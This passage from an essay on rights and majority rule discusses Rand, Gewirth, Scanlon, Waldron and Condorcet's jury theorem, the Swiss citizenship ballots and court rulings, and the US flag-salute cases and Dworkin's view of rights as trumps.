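Robert Nozick also thought that rights limit what groups may do, but in "On the Randian Argument" (1971) he denied that Rand had proved it. Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a blog post defending Rand, describes his objections. He argued that even if only living things have values, it does not follow that life is a value. Someone might add that having values is good, so whatever makes it possible is good too. But by that principle cancer would be good, because nobody would value a cure for cancer if cancer did not exist. If the principle covers only what is necessary for every value, it no longer makes cancer good, but it does make mortality good, because Rand thought that an indestructible being would have no values.

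Harry Binswanger, an associate of Rand's, replied to Nozick in a 1977 letter, which Check Your Premises later published. He argued that we can tell a goal from a mere effect only by asking what a living thing needs. A heart pumps blood and makes a sound, but only the pumping is its function, because it keeps the animal alive. But if an indestructible robot piles up stones and leaves footprints, nothing makes the piles its goal and the footprints a side effect. Binswanger also denied that Rand thought people had a duty to live. On his reading, people need morality as a means to living only if they choose to live.

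This is a reasonable account of biological functions, but it is less convincing about people, who often pursue things that do nothing for their survival. It also makes morality depend on a choice to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a suicide bomber who has chosen to die would then seem to do nothing wrong by killing other people. But his victims' right to live cannot depend on whether he wants to live.

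The weakest step in Rand's argument is the move from one person's needs to another person's duties. Sam needs the others to leave him alone, which gives him an excellent reason to resist them. But each of the five has his own life as his ultimate value, and pushing Sam would save it. Michael Huemer's *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* reconstructs Rand's argument with an unstated premise that everyone should do whatever promotes what is valuable for himself. This premise appears to imply that all five should vote yes. Rand held that the interests of rational people never conflict, but in this case Sam's interests plainly conflict with those of the five.

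Nozick raised a similar problem with the example of a parasite who lives off other people's work. Rand's defenders reply that parasites eventually run out of people to exploit, but one person might well succeed for a lifetime. Binswanger's better answer is that the parasite relies on a double standard, since his way of life works only if others live differently. But that answer depends on fairness, and Rand would need to explain why someone whose ultimate value is his own life should care about being fair when unfairness would save him.

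Rand's best defence is that by "life" she meant more than staying alive. A writer on Cato Unbound (2010) calls it most implausible that she meant only survival, and argues that she meant living as the kind of being one is. A good human life might include treating others as ends in themselves, in which case the five would fail to live well if they killed Sam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gets the explanation backwards, because the five should spare Sam on the grounds that he is an end in himself, and any improvement in their own lives is a consequence of recognising this. Even a philosopher sympathetic to Rand doubts, in *Rand's Philosophic Thought* (2010), that rights can override every other moral consideration if they are only means to flourishing.

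### Gewirth: what every agent must claim

Osterfeld, in *The Natural Rights Debate*, complains that many arguments for natural rights simply assert that something is of ultimate value and deduce the rest. Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to avoid this in *Reason and Morality* (1978) by starting from what anyone who acts must already accept. In simplified form, the argument goes as follows:

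1. I act for a purpose that I regard as good.
2. I cannot act for any purpose without freedom and basic well-being, which includes being alive.
3. I must therefore have freedom and well-being.
4. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to take them from me.
5. I claim this right because I am an agent with purposes.
6. I must therefore accept that every other agent with purposes has the same right.

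Gewirth concluded that people contradict themselves if they act while denying others these rights. The fifth step also fills a gap in Lincoln's argument about A and B. Suppose A says that he has a right to freedom because he is white. Gewirth would reply that A would need freedom just as much to act if he were not white, so he would still have to claim the right. A's real reason for claiming it is that he is an agent, and B is an agent too.

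If the argument works, the five cannot claim a right to life for themselves and deny it to Sam. Their number doesn't matter, because each makes the claim for the same reason. Gewirth also accepted duties to rescue people, but only when the rescuer would not lose something comparable. Sam would lose his life, so these duties would not give the five a right to be rescued by him.

Gewirth also defended an absolute right against deliberate killing in "Are There Any Absolute Rights?" (1981). In his example, terrorists threaten to use a nuclear weapon on a city unless a man tortures his mother to death. Gewirth held that the man must refuse, and that the terrorists would be responsible for any resulting deaths because their choice comes between his refusal and the explosion. Nobody makes such a choice in Sam's case, since the trolley has no driver. But the five still intend to stop it with Sam's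 body, so he would be the intended victim of a plan to kill him.

The fourth step of Gewirth's main argument has attracted the most criticism. A goalkeeper must keep the ball out of the net to win, but she does not think the other team has a duty to stop shooting. Similarly, someone could say that he must have freedom and will fight for it without claiming that anybody else ought to respect it. If he also admitted that other people have the same reason to fight for theirs, he would be consistent without accepting any rights.

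Deryck Beyleveld defended the step at length in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). He argued that an agent who denies that he has the right must accept that others may take his freedom away, which he cannot do while insisting that he must have freedom. This is a good reply to someone who uses words like "may" and "ought" about how people treat each other, but it is less effective against someone who talks only about what he wants and will try to get. Gewirth's argument therefore works best against people like Stephen Douglas, who claimed a right to self-government for white settlers and had to explain why others lacked it.

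### Scanlon: principles nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon held that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. To test a principle, we ask how different people would fare under it and how they would fare under an alternative. We then compare their objections one at a time. If one person's objection to the principle is stronger than anyone's objection to the alternative, that person can reasonably reject it. Scanlon did not try to convince people who don't care about justifying themselves to others.

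The agreement is imaginary, so this is very different from a vote. If five people accept a principle but a sixth could reasonably reject it, the principle fails. But the sixth person does not have a veto. If Ruth objected to every rule about the bins, the others could call her unreasonable, because some rule is necessary and another would burden somebody else more.

Sam objects to a principle that allows the others to push him, because he would die, but each of the five would die under a principle that forbids it and so has an equally strong objection. Comparing these losses one at a time gives a tie, so Scanlon needs another reason to protect Sam. The most promising one is that people have a strong interest in deciding what happens to their own bodies. If others may use someone's body whenever they need it badly enough, she can never rely on being able to refuse. The five do not have the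 same complaint, since nobody is taking over their bodies when the trolley hits them.

They could still answer that all six, like the track workers at breakfast, would have preferred the safer rule before they knew their places. Philosophers disagree about whether Scanlon's test should use people's prospects beforehand or their positions once they know who will die. Whether the test protects Sam at all might depend on which version is used.

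The test's weakest point is the word "reasonably". If we have to know that Sam has a right before we can say that his objection is reasonable, then the test does not show why he has it. Scanlon's best defence is that objections start with ordinary facts, such as pain, death or losing control of one's body, which are not themselves claims about rights. The test then gives us a way to compare them. In "Rights, Goals and Fairness" (1978), he had similarly argued for particular rights by asking what people or institutions would do without them, and whether the results would be unacceptable. But comparing the loss of control over one's body with the loss of one's life still takes judgment, and careful people might disagree.

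### Careful people who still disagree

All four philosophers could condemn the vote against Sam, but they would agree much less about ordinary politics. Rand and Gewirth both began with what a person needs in order to act, yet they reached opposite conclusions about economic rights. In *Man's Rights*, Rand listed eight rights from the Democratic Party's 1960 platform, including rights to a decent home and adequate medical care, and asked of each, "At whose expense?" She argued that such rights would force some people to work for others. Gewirth argued in *The Community of Rights* (1996) that people who cannot get what they need in order to act have a right to help from the state.

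Suppose the housemates' town votes to tax everyone to pay for medicines for the elderly. Machan thinks such a vote violates the taxpayers' rights. On Gewirth's view, voting against the tax might violate the rights of the elderly. Both conclusions are reasoned, but nobody has found an argument that persuades nearly everyone on the other side.

There may be a correct answer despite this disagreement, just as the Earth moved while people disagreed about whether it did. But astronomers eventually agreed on how to settle their dispute, and philosophers have no comparable method for disputes about rights.

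### Having a right, knowing about it and enforcing it

Whether a right exists, how anyone can know it exists, and who may enforce it are separate questions. Ruth might own her car even if Peter has good reason to think her sister only lent it to her. Even if Peter knew the car was Ruth's, he might have no authority to break into Tom's locked garage to get it back for her.

Locke argued that rights existed before governments and that people could know them by reason. In the state of nature, anybody could punish someone who violated them, but only the victim could demand compensation or waive it. Locke defended the general right to punish by asking how else a state could punish a foreigner who had never consented to its laws. He then recommended government because people are biased judges of their own disputes. This bias is a reason to have a common judge even if everyone already knows what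 the rights are, and a reason to choose that judge carefully. Locke objected to absolute monarchs because they too decide their own cases, and Madison made the same complaint about majorities.

Rand's followers have sometimes struggled to separate the questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Onkar Ghate, in which someone on a desert island tames a pig and a member of a neighbouring tribe takes it. Ghate argues that, without a government, they have no objective laws to settle their property boundaries. But they could still agree on a rule. Similarly, from the eleventh century, European merchants developed their own commercial law and enforced it in their own courts. Some cases are also obvious even where a boundary is unclear. The pig's owner may not know how far it can wander before it stops being hers, but she knows that the neighbour may not kill her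 for it.

Under Argentina's military regime of 1976 to 1983, which killed at least 9,000 people, lawyers appealed to rights that the regime's laws granted to prisoners. Carlos Nino, in *Rights* (1992), recalls that courts sometimes ordered the release of people held unjustly in response. The lawyers also criticised the laws for leaving out other fundamental rights, and Nino thought this criticism helped weaken the regime. That does not prove those rights existed, since a false belief in them might have been just as useful. But the lawyers could distinguish the rights the courts would enforce from those they thought the prisoners had.

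### Waldron: whose view should prevail?

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argues that belief in objective moral truth does little to settle who should have the final say. Suppose there is a fact about whether people have a right to medical care. Waldron points out that the fact does not enforce itself, and its existence does not show which side is right. Telling both sides that the correct view should prevail does not help, because each already thinks its own view is correct. They still need a way to decide what their town will do.

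This argument does not show that the decision should go to voters, since the same problem arises whoever decides. Waldron needs a further argument for majority decision, such as the argument from equal respect he used against Dworkin's lifeboat example.

Rand tried to avoid the problem by limiting what people may vote on. A majority vote, she wrote, is not "an epistemological validation of an idea", so it should not decide basic principles. Waldron could agree that votes do not make ideas true. But Rand assumed that the citizens of a free country already agree on the basic principle of individual rights. In the town that votes on medicines for the elderly, residents disagree about whether the tax violates rights, so they also disagree about whether the majority may decide it.

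In *Taking disagreement seriously*, David Enoch finds central difficulties both in Waldron's general political philosophy and in his case against judicial review. Enoch's wider work on disagreement suggests one of the best replies to Waldron. If someone refuses to push Sam, it is a mistake to say that she is merely imposing her own view. Her reason is that Sam has a right to live, not that she believes he does and her beliefs should prevail. Similarly, a doctor prescribes penicillin because the patient has an infection, not because the doctor has an opinion about it.

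Critics of Waldron also point out that people disagree about voting procedures, not just rights. If disagreement about Sam's right should make her set aside her own judgment, disagreement about majority rule should make Waldron set aside his. At some point he has to rely on what he thinks is true about fairness, even though other careful people reject it. He can answer that the town must use some procedure and cannot wait until everyone agrees on one. That is a good practical answer, but it does not show why majority rule should be exempt from the doubts that apply to everything else.

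The reply about Sam works better for someone deciding what to do herself than for a community deciding whom to put in charge. A fanatic can also say that he is acting on the truth and not on his opinion, so a rule that lets people act on the truth will in practice let them act on whatever they firmly believe. The bystander can refuse to push Sam without waiting for the town to vote on his rights, but it doesn't follow that she may collect a medicine tax from her neighbours because she is sure they owe it.

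### Can a majority be evidence about rights?

Voters might not create a right and still be good at recognising one. Condorcet's result about independent voters, known as the jury theorem, has a general formula. Let *n* voters, an odd number, choose between two options, and let each independently be right with probability *p*. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

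where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Adding this up for every *k* greater than *n*/2 gives the chance that the majority is right.

With eleven voters, the majority is right when at least six of them are. There are 462 ways to choose six people from eleven, so if *p* is 0.6, the chance that exactly six are right is 462 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵, or about 22%.

| How many of the eleven are right | If each has a 60% chance | If each has a 40% chance |
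|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22.1% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 23.6% | 7.0% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 2.3% |
| 9 | 8.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 0.4% | Less than 0.1% |
| Any majority | About 75% | About 25% |

The larger the group, the more the majority's accuracy depends on whether each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if that chance is 40%. To find out which kind of voters we have, we would have to compare their past votes with answers we already have good reason to accept. So anyone who uses Condorcet's jury theorem to defend a majority's view of rights still needs another way of reasoning about rights.

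Condorcet's jury theorem cannot support the claim that voting creates rights. Condorcet assumed that a correct answer existed before anyone voted, and calculated how likely the majority was to choose it. If the vote itself made an answer correct, the majority would be right every time, and there would be no need to calculate how likely that was.

Shared prejudice breaks his assumptions in two ways. It can make each voter more likely to be wrong than right, and it makes voters tend to be wrong on the same questions. Suppose eleven voters decide many questions. On three-quarters of them, no prejudice is involved and each voter has a 70% chance of being right. On the rest, a shared prejudice lowers this to 30%. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, as in the table. But the majority is right about 92% of the time on the ordinary questions and only about 8% of the time on the others, or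 about 71% overall. Adding more voters can never raise the total above 75%, because the majority in a very large group would get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the others wrong.

Voters' average accuracy can hide mistakes they share on particular subjects. In Kansas, white voters might have judged sensibly about roads and schools while sharing the same false beliefs about Black people. Their record on roads would have been no reason to trust them about slavery. People who need their rights protected are often the targets of a common prejudice, so majorities can be least reliable about the rights that most need protection. Condorcet, who opposed slavery, recognised that large assemblies could do badly when their members shared prejudices.

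A five-to-one vote would be fairly good evidence under his original assumptions. Suppose six impartial strangers judge whether pushing Sam is permissible, each with an independent 60% chance of being right. If they split five to one, someone who started out thinking the two answers equally likely should become about 84% confident in the majority's answer. But if the five workers would vote yes to save themselves whether or not pushing Sam was permissible, their votes should not change that person's initial view.

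## Swiss citizenship ballots: must a decision about a person give reasons?

Voters who share a prejudice can be least reliable about the people who most need protection. In some Swiss municipalities, citizens voted by secret ballot on named applicants for citizenship, which left unusually good records of how much this can matter. The ballots also raise the question of whether people who make a decision about someone owe that person an explanation.

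A foreigner who wants a Swiss passport has to become a citizen of a municipality and a canton as well as of the country, and the municipality largely decides. At the time of the citizenship ballots, applicants needed twelve years' residence and a clean criminal record, and local officials interviewed them about their language skills, finances and familiarity with Swiss life. Most municipalities then voted by show of hands at a citizens' assembly. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) identified 44 that used secret ballots instead. Officials sent voters a leaflet describing each applicant, and applicants, who could not vote themselves, became Swiss if they won a majority.

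### The vote in Emmen

Emmen, a suburb of Lucerne, adopted citizenship ballots in 1999 after 58% of its voters supported an initiative by a small anti-immigration party. On 12 March 2000 the town voted on 23 applications from 56 people.

| Origin | Applications | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 4 | 8 | All approved |
| Former Yugoslavia | 16 | 38 | All refused |
| Turkish family, Hungarian man, Polish-Dutch family | 3 | 10 | All refused |

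When some of the refused applicants from the former Yugoslavia complained, the cantonal government replied that the voters' freedom came first unless someone proved discrimination beyond any doubt. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, the Bundesgericht, disagreed in the first of two rulings it gave on 9 July 2003.

In *BGE 129 I 217* (2003), the judges of the Bundesgericht looked for an explanation of the result other than prejudice and found none. The Italians had lived in Switzerland longer on average, but a young Italian born there won his vote while two applicants of about the same age from the former Yugoslavia, also born there, lost theirs. The Hungarian had lived there longest of all, and he lost too. Jobs, incomes and hobbies did not distinguish the groups either. Before the vote, a self-styled committee for preserving the Swiss race had handed out leaflets against "Jugos". The judges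 accepted that most voters might not share such views, but treated the leaflets as further evidence of prejudice.

The judges also held that citizens who vote on an application act for the municipality, so the constitutional ban on discrimination binds them as it binds officials. The right to vote freely does not include a right to have an unlawful result enforced. They saw no reason to require stronger proof of discrimination by voters than by officials, since nobody can show directly why thousands of people voted as they did in a secret ballot.

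The applicants had no legal right to citizenship, but they did have a right not to be rejected because of their origin. Similarly, a job applicant has no claim to the job, but an employer who rejects her because of her race wrongs her.

### Why a secret ballot cannot give reasons

The second ruling concerned the city of Zurich, where the Swiss People's Party (SVP), the country's main right-wing party, had proposed similar ballots. The city's parliament declared the proposal invalid before anyone could vote on it, and the party appealed.

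Lawyers had long compared naturalisation to a pardon, which the authorities may refuse without explanation because nobody has a right to one. The Bundesgericht rejected this view in *BGE 129 I 232* (2003). A naturalisation decision applies the law to an individual case, because it settles one person's legal status after an inquiry into whether she meets the requirements. She therefore has a procedural right, distinct from a right to vote, to a hearing. This includes being told why she was refused, whether or not she had a right to be naturalised.

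The judges thought that having to give reasons makes people check their own thinking. Reasons also help the applicant judge whether she has grounds to appeal, and let a court see whether anyone discriminated against her. Unlike older writers, the judges concluded that the authorities' wide discretion was an argument for requiring reasons, because a vague standard leaves more room for irrelevant motives.

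Some lawyers suggested that a local official could work out the reasons after the vote, but people who vote the same way may have different reasons. Suppose 100 people vote and an applicant loses by 60 to 40. Twenty of her opponents think her German is poor, twenty dislike her country of origin, and twenty are protesting against federal asylum policy. No reason has majority support. If the official writes that her German is poor, he hides that she would have won by 60 to 40 if the twenty who disliked her country of origin had voted for her.

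Another suggestion was to omit from the leaflets anything that might prompt discrimination. The judges replied that even the applicant's name might have to be omitted, and that voters would then know too little to judge her. But telling them enough would mean sending details of her income, family and reputation to 101,625 people. The judges concluded that no arrangement in a city of that size could respect both her privacy and the voters' need for information.

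### The case for a political decision

The SVP's members in the St. Gallen cantonal parliament complained in their *Standesinitiative für die Wahrung der Volksrechte bei Einbürgerungen* that the court had put itself above the people. They called it grotesque to require reasons for popular votes.

The complaint has a serious argument behind it. New citizens share power with the existing ones, so a decision about who joins affects every later decision. Voters who reject a candidate for mayor don't have to explain themselves, and the secret ballot protects them from pressure by the candidate's friends. Similarly, if three housemates were choosing a fourth, most people would let any of them vote no without giving a reason.

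But the applicants in Emmen already lived there. They paid taxes and obeyed the laws, and the vote decided whether they would have an equal say in those laws. A closer comparison is a fourth housemate who has paid rent for twelve years without a vote on the house rules. The candidate for mayor is also different, because he wants authority over the voters, while an applicant wants equal standing with them. These replies may support a stronger conclusion than the court needed. If living under a community's laws for twelve years gives someone a claim to equal standing, she may be entitled to citizenship itself, not just to an explanation.

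The SVP charged that the court had reduced naturalisation to a mere administrative act. In reply, the legal scholar Zimmerli (2003) pointed out that the state normally settles people's legal position through such acts. This answers the suggestion that an administrative act is something lesser, but it doesn't address the party's claim that naturalisation was not an administrative matter.

The party had allies in the upper house, where 31 members co-signed a parliamentary initiative in response to the rulings, according to the Schweizer Parlament. The initiative aimed to let cantons keep popular votes and to narrow the courts' review of them. The SVP collected the 100,000 signatures needed for a national vote on amending the constitution. Its amendment would have let each municipality choose its own procedure, including secret ballots, and abolished the right to appeal.

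On 1 June 2008, 64% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to reverse the ban on citizenship ballots. They could have overturned the ban, whereas the German parliament could not have amended away the ruling on hijacked airliners. A national majority refused to give local majorities their power back, so this was not simply a conflict between judges and the people. The vote does not prove that applicants have a right to reasons. Everyone who voted was already a citizen, and the arguments for giving reasons would have been just as good if the result had gone the other way.

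Parliament chose a compromise. Since 2009 federal law has allowed assemblies to vote on applicants, but they can refuse one only if somebody proposes the refusal and gives reasons. Emmen had already given up its ballots. Hirter, in a chronicle of Swiss politics, reports that the municipality's voters decided by two to one to leave applications to a commission, and that even the local SVP was in favour.

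### How much origin mattered

To find out whether Emmen was exceptional, Hainmueller and Hangartner collected the leaflets and results of 2,429 secret ballots held in the 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003. The leaflets gave them the same information that most voters had, so they could compare applicants whose descriptions were similar except for their origin. On average, 37% of votes were against the applicant.

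| Applicant | Compared with | Change in "no" votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| From the former Yugoslavia | From richer northern or western Europe | +14.6 |
| From Turkey | From richer northern or western Europe | +13.3 |
| From southern Europe | From richer northern or western Europe | −1.4 (possibly chance) |
| In a highly skilled job | In a low-skilled job | −2.6 |
| Born in Switzerland | Born abroad | −2.1 |
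| With excellent language skills | With sufficient language skills | −1.1 (possibly chance) |

The law required voters to consider integration, but speaking good German had almost no effect on an applicant's result. Ten more years in Switzerland reduced the "no" vote by less than two percentage points, so a Turkish applicant would have needed about 76 extra years of residence to offset the effect of nationality. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 30 percentage points more likely to be rejected.

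Some voters knew applicants personally or had heard gossip that was not in the leaflet. If such information explained the results, origin should have mattered less in larger towns, where fewer voters know any one applicant, but it mattered about as much there. Hainmueller and Hangartner also calculated that a hidden factor could account for the difference only if it predicted the results almost perfectly and was many times more common in one group than in the other.

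Hainmueller and Hangartner then asked why origin mattered. Voters might have used it as a clue to how well an applicant had integrated. If so, good qualifications should have helped Turkish and Yugoslav applicants most, by countering low expectations, and they did help them most. But the penalty for origin was also much larger in municipalities that had voted against immigration in a national referendum, which suggests hostility. The researchers attribute roughly 40% of the penalty to voters using origin as a clue and 60% to hostility. The split is uncertain, since voters in hostile towns may also have had lower expectations. An applicant with perfect German could complain in either case, because voters were judging her by other people from her country.

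Being refused citizenship did applicants lasting harm. Later studies by Hainmueller, Hangartner and other researchers compared applicants who had barely won with those who had barely lost. One found that citizenship strongly improved people's long-term social integration, and another (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Ward 2019) found that it also helped them economically. Voters who refused someone for being poorly integrated therefore made it harder for that person to integrate.

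### When councils took over

These results leave open whether politicians would have decided differently. Hainmueller and Hangartner tested this in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), using records from about 1,400 municipalities between 1991 and 2009. The rulings of 2003 ended secret ballots on citizenship. After the Bundesgericht's *BGE 130 I 140* (2004), which tolerated votes at open assemblies only for the time being, several cantons moved those decisions to councils as well. In all, about 600 municipalities had to switch.

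In simplified form, their model is

*Y* = *m* + *t* + *δD*

where *Y* is the percentage of eligible foreigners who become citizens in a given municipality and year, *m* is that municipality's usual level, and *t* is the effect of the year on all municipalities. *D* is 1 if citizens vote on applicants and 0 if the council does, so *δ* is the effect of popular votes. Suppose one town switches and its rate rises from 2% to 3.5%, while the rate in a town that keeps its assembly rises from 2% to 2.3%. The switch then accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5 points.

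The estimate of *δ* was −1.22, meaning that the share of eligible foreigners who became citizens each year was 1.22 percentage points lower under popular votes than under a council. The average under popular votes was 2%, so moving to a council raised the rate by about 60%.

The comparison is informative because these towns had to give up popular votes, whereas towns that chose to do so might already have been growing more welcoming. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so applicants could not have timed them to suit the new procedure. In the five years before the switch, naturalization rates in these towns followed the same trend as elsewhere, and municipalities that kept popular votes saw no unusual rise after the rulings. The rate also didn't change for people married to Swiss citizens, whose applications went to a federal office. Together, these checks are very convincing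 evidence that the change in procedure raised naturalization rates.

It is harder to say why councils approved more people. Hainmueller and Hangartner considered four explanations:

- Councils might have worked faster. That would have produced a brief surge as they cleared old cases, but the effect grew over the next three years.
- Councils might have known more about applicants. But voters had detailed leaflets, or could question applicants at the assembly.
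- Politicians might have been more tolerant than voters. A general difference in tolerance should have helped applicants everywhere, yet the switch made almost no difference where the SVP was weak and a large one where it was strong.
- Politicians had to justify refusals that a court might review. This would help most where prejudice was strongest, and applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia did gain the most.

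They favour the last explanation. They also found that councils approved more people in the year after a successful appeal, while popular votes showed no such pattern. This comparison is weak because the figures for popular votes came from only 35 municipalities, too few to rule out an equally large effect. Nobody had measured politicians' private attitudes, so greater tolerance may explain part of the rise.

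The switch had a similar effect whether a municipality had previously used secret ballots (80%) or assemblies (72%), so secrecy was probably not the main problem. People at an assembly can hear one another's objections, but they can still vote for reasons they never mention. In a later case, the Bundesgericht held that an assembly gives no reasons if it rejects, without any discussion, the council's recommendation to approve an applicant.

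### Voting on a rule or on a person

The court objected only to popular votes that directly settle one person's legal position. Citizens may still vote on spending and on laws, including the law that sets the conditions for citizenship.

Suppose a town votes to require ten years' residence and a language test for citizenship. People can argue about whether the test is too hard without knowing anything about a particular applicant, and after the vote applicants can find out what they have to do. If the town instead votes on whether Mrs Petrović meets the standard, the answer depends on facts about her. She may be able to show that the voters have those facts wrong, but only if someone tells her what they believe.

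A general rule can still be unjust, because voters can write it to target the people they have in mind, for example by excluding everyone born in the former Yugoslavia. Hainmueller and Hangartner suspect that minorities would do worse in votes on whole groups, because people tend to think better of individuals than of the groups they belong to. But the ground for exclusion is explicit in such a rule, so unfair treatment is easier to identify and a court can examine that ground.

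### Reasons that hide motives

A council can also discriminate and then write down a respectable reason. When the municipality of Birr refused a married couple, it objected to the wife's headscarf, but added that her German was only moderate and that she could answer only some of the questions about Swiss government. The Bundesgericht overturned the husband's refusal and upheld the wife's. Her German may have been the problem, but a council that objected only to an applicant's headscarf could learn from this case to cite her German instead.

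A duty to give reasons therefore cannot guarantee honest ones. But it limits the pretexts a council can use, because the council cannot plausibly complain about the German of someone who speaks it perfectly. A Turkish applicant refused for mistakes that the council overlooked in an Italian can point to the difference. This may be why approvals rose most where hostility was greatest, even if the councillors were as prejudiced as the voters. The protection is weakest for applicants like the wife in Birr, because a prejudiced council can cite their real shortcomings.

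## The flag salute: who should decide what rights people have?

Swiss voters had a chance in 2008 to restore the citizenship ballots that their highest court had banned. In the US, by contrast, a Supreme Court ruling that a law violates a constitutional right is usually final, because amending the Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In two cases about schoolchildren who would not salute the flag, the justices disagreed sharply about using their power to overturn laws against majorities.

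### Two expelled children

The public schools of Minersville, Pennsylvania, expelled Lillian Gobitas, aged twelve, and her brother William, aged ten, for refusing to salute the flag. The family were Jehovah's Witnesses and believed that the Bible forbade the gesture. Since children had to attend school, their parents had to pay for private schooling. Their father sued and won in two lower courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him eight to one in *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940). The family's name is misspelled in the case title.

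Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority. He accepted that the government may not interfere with what people believe, but he thought religious objections had never excused anyone from a general law that was not aimed at religion. He argued that the country's security depended on national unity, and that judges did not know enough about education to say that a daily salute would not promote it. If the school excused some children, he thought, others might start to have doubts. Frankfurter suggested he might have excused the children if the choice had been his. But he thought people who disliked the rule should persuade their fellow citizens to repeal it, and that doing so would be good training in liberty.

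This advice was of little use to the Gobitas children. They were too young to vote, and Jehovah's Witnesses were few, unpopular and, because of their religion, generally unwilling to vote. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, who dissented alone, objected that the Court was surrendering "the liberty of small minorities to the popular will". He added that a school could teach loyalty through history lessons without making children declare something they did not believe.

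Frankfurter also treated the rule as though the Pennsylvania legislature had adopted it, when it came from the school board of one small town. Out of respect for elected legislatures, he deferred to a board with a much weaker claim to speak for the people of the state.

### After the ruling

The Court announced its decision in June 1940, as German armies overran France and Americans worried about traitors at home. Mobs had already begun attacking Jehovah's Witnesses, and the attacks now multiplied. The American Civil Liberties Union reported nearly 1,500 victims in more than 300 communities that year. In Kennebunk, Maine, a mob burned the Witnesses' meeting hall. The ruling did not permit any of this, and the war might have led to violence anyway. But one southern sheriff told a reporter that the Witnesses were traitors because the Supreme Court had said so.

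More schools also made the salute compulsory. In January 1942 West Virginia's board of education did so for the whole state, in a resolution that borrowed heavily from Frankfurter's opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943) describes the penalties. A school had to expel a child who refused and could not readmit her until she complied. In the meantime she was unlawfully absent, so her parents faced a fine of up to $50 and 30 days in jail. Officials threatened to send some children to reformatories for young criminals.

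Parents and teachers, the Scouts and the Red Cross complained that the salute looked too much like Hitler's, and the board seems to have altered it slightly for them. The Witnesses offered to recite their own pledge, promising to respect the flag and obey every law consistent with God's, but the board made no concession to them. Political persuasion worked mainly for people the board had some reason to please.

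### Jackson against Frankfurter

In June 1943 the Court reversed itself by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the purpose of a bill of rights was to put certain subjects beyond the reach of majorities, and that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote".

Jackson concluded that the state could not force anyone to profess a belief, whatever their religion, so he did not have to decide whether Witnesses deserved an exemption. A child who stayed silent stopped nobody else from saluting, so the only conflict was between her and the authorities. He also thought that compulsion was a poor way to produce unity, because people would fight over whose creed the schools should impose, and governments that began by suppressing dissent had often ended by killing dissenters. In reply to Frankfurter's point about expertise, he said that protecting liberty was the judges' job, however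 little they knew about schools.

Frankfurter, who was Jewish, dissented. He began by saying that a member of the most persecuted minority in history was unlikely to be indifferent to freedom. But he thought a judge should ask only whether a reasonable legislature could have passed the law, whatever the judge's own opinion of it. According to Teaching American History's *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, he quoted an earlier justice, Oliver Wendell Holmes, as saying that legislatures are guardians of liberty as much as courts are, and he feared that people would take less part in politics if judges settled their disputes. He also pointed out that thirteen justices had at some time found nothing unconstitutional in compulsory salutes, and he thought it was hard to call legislators unreasonable for agreeing with them.

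Jackson had the better argument about the salute, but his claim about voting is too simple. The First Amendment, which he relied on, became law through votes in Congress and the states, and a large enough majority could repeal it. The children also won by a vote of the justices. They would have lost if the three justices who had changed their minds since 1940 had not done so, or if the two who had joined the Court since then had sided with Frankfurter. Jackson could reply that the vote only determined whether the Court would protect the children's right, and that they would have had the right even if they had lost. This is a good reply, but a legislature could also say that its votes only determine whether it will protect a right.

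### When voters choose unequal votes

The school board had acted without asking the voters, but in *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly of Colorado* (1964), the Court struck down a plan that voters had approved. In 1962 Coloradans had chosen between two ways of electing their legislature. One would have based both chambers on population. The other based the lower house mainly on population but gave rural areas extra seats in the senate, so that about a third of the state's people could elect a majority of senators. The second plan won by 305,700 votes to 172,725 and carried every county, including those that would lose influence.

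The Court struck it down by six votes to three. Chief Justice Earl Warren, who quoted Jackson, held that a majority of voters could not take away an individual's right to an equally weighted vote. Justice Potter Stewart objected that the voters had made an informed and reasonable choice.

Henning's castaways may give up the advantage of numbers by voting for a coin toss, but that settles only one rescue, whereas the Colorado plan would have given some citizens less influence over many later decisions. A Denver resident who voted for the plan could give up her own claim to an equal say, but not her neighbour's, or that of a child who would reach voting age in ten years. The best argument for the plan is that Colorado's voters could still have repealed it by another statewide ballot, in which every vote would have counted equally. The Court thought this was not enough, since a person should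 not have to win a majority to get back a right she already has.

### Rights as trumps

Jackson placed rights beyond the reach of majorities but did not fully explain why they belong there. Ronald Dworkin, who compared rights to trumps, tried to explain it in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) and later essays. He began with the appeal of utilitarianism, which seems to treat people as equals because it counts everyone's preferences the same. But he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what someone will have or do herself, from external preferences, which are about what other people should have or do.

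Suppose a town can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. Swimmers want the pool for themselves. Some people who never swim also want it, because they admire athletes and think actors are frivolous. If the town counts these "external preferences", as Dworkin called them, actors lose partly because other people think less of them. Dworkin considered this a form of double counting, since swimmers benefit from both their own preferences and other people's preferences on their behalf. The problem is worse when the external preference is racial contempt. Officials can rarely separate the two kinds of preferences in a vote, so Dworkin proposed giving people rights against decisions that external preferences are likely to determine.

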